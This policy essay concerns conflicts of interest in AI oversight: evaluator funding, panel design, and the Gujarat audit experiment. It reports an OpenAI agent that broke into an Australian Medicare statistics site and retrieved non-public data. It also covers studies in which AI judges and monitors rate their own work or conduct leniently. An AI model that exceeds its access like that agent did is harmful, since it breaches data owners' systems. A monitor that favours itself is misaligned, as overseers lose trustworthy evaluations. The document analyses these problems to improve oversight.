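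An OpenAI agent's Medicare breach is the best-documented test of whether a developer tells outsiders about its failures. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards. It failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into the Medicare statistics site and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

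OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and test runs. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach. It emailed a public address for security tips at 2.42 in the morning, and nobody at the agency noticed the email for about 36 hours.

The first 54 days suggest poor monitoring, since there is no sign that OpenAI knew. The other 29 are harder to excuse. OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking a report before sending it is reasonable, but the agency could not fix a flaw it did not know about. It took the site offline only on 15 September, after its staff confirmed the problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids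 full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October and accepted that the company should have given notice sooner, even with partial information.

The government was not fully open either. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. In the meantime, the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without "mutual agreement". An official whose website has a security flaw also has a reason to keep it quiet, so telling a government does not guarantee that the public will find out.

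### Judging a record that the company discloses

At the October hearing, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not reported it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting failures that others might not have found. But if outsiders know of a breach only because the company reported it, they cannot tell how many more it has missed or kept to itself.

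A count of disclosed incidents can make the worse company look better. Suppose one developer's agents cause 20 breaches, and it finds and reports 18. A rival's agents cause 40, but the rival barely searches and finds and reports only four. The public sees 18 breaches at the more careful company and four at the other. If governments punish developers according to the number they report, each developer has a reason to stop looking for breaches.

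Pauses are difficult to judge for a similar reason. Outsiders can see that a company has not released a model, but they usually cannot see whether it stopped training one, what its tests found, or how often its staff recommended a delay and were overruled. The best evidence of how a conflict of interest affects a developer would be its decisions to go ahead after finding a danger, which are the decisions it is least likely to announce. Boeing's decisions of this kind became public because congressional investigators obtained about 600,000 pages of records.

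Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases like OpenAI's involving the country's government websites. Its agents may have behaved better, or its search may have been less thorough. To find out which, an investigator would need to search both companies' records in the same way.

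## How can a decision be arranged when everyone available has a stake?

When every available reviewer has a conflict of interest, an institution can still change who chooses the reviewers, who pays them and who checks their work. Economists tested all three changes together on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, and the auditors' reports became much more accurate.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

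In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report to the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for filing false reports. But a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while an honest audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

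Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. They took 473 factories around two large cities and randomly chose about half for a new system:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per factory.
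- Engineering colleges that never audited these factories made unannounced visits and measured a random 20% of the readings again, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

Towards the end, the colleges also checked factories under the old system. The legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the limit and that 73% were at between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

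The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories under the new one. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors, which is encouraging for any field that has no substitute reviewers.

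About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cleaner water. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. Accurate reports mainly changed behaviour where the regulator was willing to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of the mildest violations.

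Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but that comparison was not randomized. The changes probably depended on one another. Without re-checks, auditors could take the higher fee and still invent readings, and if re-checks were the only change, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient with factories that might hire them again. The researchers also warn that re-checkers might start colluding with auditors over time.

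The same system would be harder to run for AI. A college can go back and measure the same chimney, but an evaluator who repeats a test needs the same version of the model. Brundage and colleagues report that developers have updated models during an evaluation, or switched to weaker versions without notice when their systems were overloaded. Gujarat also had more than 30 audit firms and hundreds of factories, while there are only a handful of frontier developers. An evaluator randomly assigned to one of them this year will probably work with it again soon, and may want to stay on good terms.

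### Who should pay the evaluators?

The proposal closest to the Gujarat system is a pooled fund. In Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie suggest that each developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. It would also move evaluators to a different company after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

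With a pooled fund, a developer could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with another contract. But developers as a group would still supply most of the money, whereas the factories in Gujarat did not finance the pool there. If contributions were voluntary, developers could leave once the fund chose evaluators they disliked. A compulsory levy would solve much of this problem, though whoever ran the fund would still need to resist industry pressure over which evaluators count as qualified.

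A publicly funded institute takes no money from developers. The UK's AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its American counterpart has substantially less. But a government that wants rapid growth can cut an institute's budget after an awkward report, just as a developer can decline to renew a contract. The institute also needs access to the models, as METR does.

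In an essay for AI Frontiers, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance, with a minimum amount of cover set by the state. The insurer would assess the developer's safety, or hire specialists to do so, and charge accordingly. It would have a financial reason to be accurate because it would have to pay the claims if it underestimated the danger. A major new training run or a decision to let anyone download a model would trigger a new assessment. The government would need to check only that developers were covered and insurers were solvent and properly run, without judging the models itself.

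Fire insurers set a good precedent in 1894. They had to pay when faulty wiring burned a building down, so they backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. The Institute for Law and AI explains that insurers also try to prevent accidents because lower risks let them cut premiums and win customers.

The incentive fails for the worst disasters. An insurer with $20 billion of capital loses the same $20 billion whether a disaster costs $20 billion or $2 trillion, so its premium will barely reflect the difference. Weil acknowledges this limit and would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of catastrophic risks. He also argues that much of what prevents ordinary claims, such as better containment of models during tests, prevents catastrophes too. That seems right for accidents like the Hugging Face attack, but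 less so for a danger that causes no small claims first.

Insurers would also need good evidence to set a price. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify their customers' security. A 2026 commentary in Fortune similarly argues that nobody has an independent way to tell whether a developer's safety practices are excellent or mediocre. Insurance would therefore create demand for evaluators but would not supply them.

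Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any payment model, because there is so little evidence. The Gujarat results support a pooled fund if contributions are compulsory and somebody re-checks the work. Insurance could also cover ordinary harms, and governments could pay for the re-checks, especially those that require classified information.

### Choosing the people who decide

Even if someone else pays the evaluator, an organiser must still choose the panel that uses the results. Before relying on conflicted members, the organiser should search for unconflicted ones and record whom it asked, what terms it offered and why anyone refused. This record lets outsiders see whether the search was serious. The organiser should publish the requirements for membership first, so that outsiders can object if only insiders could meet them.

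A candidate who cannot yet sell her shares in the developer could promise to give away any later gain, if the company's rules allowed it. She would still have friends at the company and might hope to work there again. A waiting period before she could return would help with the second problem, but might discourage her from serving.

If some seats remain empty, the organiser can fill them by lot, as California does with conflicted local officials. A lottery makes it harder for a company to influence members in advance. But it doesn't remove a bias that every candidate shares, and whoever draws up the list of candidates can still rig the lottery.

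The organiser can instead balance opposed interests, for example by appointing one person with ties to the developer and another with ties to a rival. Hobbes's argument from fairness supports this arrangement because neither side gains an advantage. But each appointee may vote for her own side regardless of the evidence, which leaves the decision to whoever holds the remaining seat. The two rivals may also agree on a weak standard that suits them both.

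### Limiting what they can decide

Conflicted experts can give evidence but not vote, provided the voting members can understand the evidence and someone else summarizes it. Experts from the other side should question them, and both groups should leave before the panel deliberates.

A panel leaves less room for favouritism if it sets its rules before it knows the facts of a case. It might decide, before anyone tests a model, that the model won't be released if it reaches a certain score on a hacking test. Such a rule can still fail. In Gujarat, the limit on particulates was clear, but auditors falsely reported readings just below it. The people with a stake must therefore not control the measurements. They also must not be able to rewrite the rule, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

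Delaying when a rule takes effect can also reduce the deciders' stake in it. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, a change in the pay of members of Congress cannot take effect until after the next election to the House of Representatives. Members can still vote themselves a rise, but some will have lost their seats before it begins. Similarly, engineers from competing AI developers could write test standards that take effect two years later, when they cannot be sure whose models will be ahead. This works less well for a company that knows its own plans, and it is useless for a danger that exists now.

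Published reasons help outsiders challenge a decision if the panel explains why it rejected the strongest opposing evidence. A standard sentence that fits every case, like the one the National Academies use to explain unavoidable conflicts, gives them nothing to challenge. A second body can also review the decision. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would face the same shortage of experts, but it could check a sample of the work, as the colleges did, which would take far fewer people than repeating every audit.

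Finally, a decision can be set to expire. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, so that the finding lapses automatically if a key assumption stops being true. For example, approval of a model that cannot browse the internet would end when the developer gave it a browser. Somebody has to notice the change, though, and the developer may prefer not to report it. An early tool called stampr-AI checks from outside whether a model has changed. A fixed end date is cruder but does not depend on anyone noticing a change, although a busy panel may renew approvals without reviewing them again.

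### Could an AI model be the neutral reviewer?

An AI model owns no shares and can read far more evidence than a panel of people, but recent experiments show that models often favour their own work.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models to mark answers against yes-or-no criteria. A program could check many of these criteria, such as whether an answer contained commas or a piece of code passed a test, so the researchers knew the correct marks. They measured how often each model wrongly passed its own failed answers, compared with those from unrelated models.

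On the coding tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass failed code if the code was its own. The ratio is so high partly because GPT-5 was the most accurate marker, with 97% of its marks correct, and rarely passed other models' failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 1.8 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of other models, and several models showed no clear bias. On medical answers, where the criteria were more subjective, GPT-5 marked itself about four points higher than a panel of models did. A majority vote of models from five different families reduced but did not remove the bias on the comma-style tests.

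A model's preferences can also depend on which model it identifies as. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match pleasant and unpleasant words with the names of AI models. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each favoured their own names in 87% to 98% of answers. The preference disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o without instructions identifying it as ChatGPT. When they told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini almost every time. The models also preferred their own companies and chief executives.

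Hiding names should therefore be an easy way to reduce this bias. It may not be enough when a model marks its own work, because Pombal and colleagues found that the bias is related to how well a model can identify its own answers.

The evidence is mixed. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) cautions that a model may give its own answers higher marks because they really are better, so researchers need an independent measure of quality. *UDA* (2025) found that on one set of questions, models' bias towards their own answers ranged from minus 38% to plus 90%, so some models underrated their own work. These experiments all used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

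A more specific worry in safety reviews is that a model may have to judge its own conduct. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) compares the risk ratings, from 0 to 10, that models give an action when it is hypothetical and when the test presents it as something they have just done. According to its subtitle, AI monitors "go easy on themselves".

Developers already rely on such judgements. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. It disclosed that its own models had made the ratings. A favourable bias could have inflated Claude's share, though the rise since February is harder to explain that way if the same bias affected both months. METR had a similar difficulty when it used an OpenAI model to analyse an attack in which some of the agents ran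 on that model.

A developer could also train its model, deliberately or not, to be lenient toward its own work. Using a rival's model avoids this but gives the rival influence over the result. The sensible arrangement is to use models from several companies, hide whose work they are judging, and have people re-check a random sample. Models can then help a panel find evidence in thousands of documents, but they should not vote.

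### A worked example of a release panel

Suppose a panel of seven must decide whether a developer may release a new model. Twelve people are qualified to serve. Four have no ties to the developer, five have indirect ties, such as past consulting work or shares held through an investment fund, and three own its shares directly.

The organiser seats the four people without ties and advertises the other three seats. If the search finds another person without ties, that person takes a seat. If it finds nobody, the organiser chooses three of the five people with indirect ties by lot, so each has a 60% chance of serving. The three shareholders give evidence and answer questions but don't vote, like IARC's invited specialists. The panel's chair is one of the four people without ties, for the same reason that a lead auditor should not own shares in the company being audited.

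Release needs four votes. The three members with ties cannot approve it alone, but if they vote together they need only one more vote from the other four. The panel could prevent this by also requiring three of the four unconflicted members to agree.

Suppose three of those four people turn out to have indirect ties too. Only one person without ties remains, and the organiser has to draw six of eight people by lot. The six can approve a release whatever she thinks, so a majority vote no longer gives much protection. The panel can require her agreement as well as a majority vote for release.

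The table compares these rules using invented numbers and assumes that members vote independently. If a model is unsafe, each unconflicted member has a 20% chance of voting to release it, and each conflicted member has a 40% chance. If the model is safe, the chances are 80% and 90%.

| Panel | Rule for release | Chance of releasing an unsafe model | Chance of delaying a safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
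| Four without ties, three with | Any four votes | 10% | 1% |
| Four without ties, three with | Four votes, including three from members without ties | 2% | 18% |
| Four without ties, sitting alone | Three votes | 3% | 18% |
| One without ties, six with | Any four votes | 23% | Under 1% |
| One without ties, six with | Four votes, including hers | 9% | 20% |

A panel of only the four members without conflicts does almost as well as the full panel under its stricter rule. If the law allows a panel of four, the organiser should therefore leave the other three seats empty and hear the three conflicted experts as witnesses, unless the four members could not understand their evidence.

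When only one panel member has no ties, giving her a veto cuts the risk of an unsafe release from 23% to 9%. But one person can be wrong, ill or under pressure, and the developer will know whom to lobby. She should have to publish her reasons, and a second body should be able to send the question back to the panel. The organiser should also keep looking for members without ties, since even one more would make the panel less dependent on her.

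### When "do not release yet" is an acceptable answer

The stricter rules are attractive only if delay is tolerable. Suppose one in ten models the panel reviews is unsafe. Across 100 models, giving the only unconflicted member a veto would prevent between one and two unsafe releases and delay about 18 additional safe ones. That is worthwhile if an unsafe release does more than about twelve times as much harm as a delay. If the delay is a month, a model that could help someone attack a power grid easily meets that test, but a slightly better translation tool may not.

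Delay is usually acceptable if people can keep using the previous model and the panel must vote again on a fixed date. It is even easier to justify when the developer plans to let anyone download the model, because the developer cannot take those copies back. It is much harder to justify if the new version fixes a dangerous flaw or if a less careful rival would move ahead.

If the developer is already using the model internally and that use is dangerous, the panel has to be able to restrict it too.

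A panel member with ties to a developer's rival could keep voting to wait. Whenever the panel refuses, it should therefore state what evidence would change the result, so that the developer knows what to provide and outsiders can see if the panel later asks for something else.

The default for when a panel cannot assemble enough qualified members also affects how many unconflicted experts there will be. If the developer may launch its model anyway, it benefits each time it hires another specialist or keeps a former employee bound to silence. If it must wait until enough people are able to judge the model, it has a reason to give outsiders access and release former employees from confidentiality agreements.
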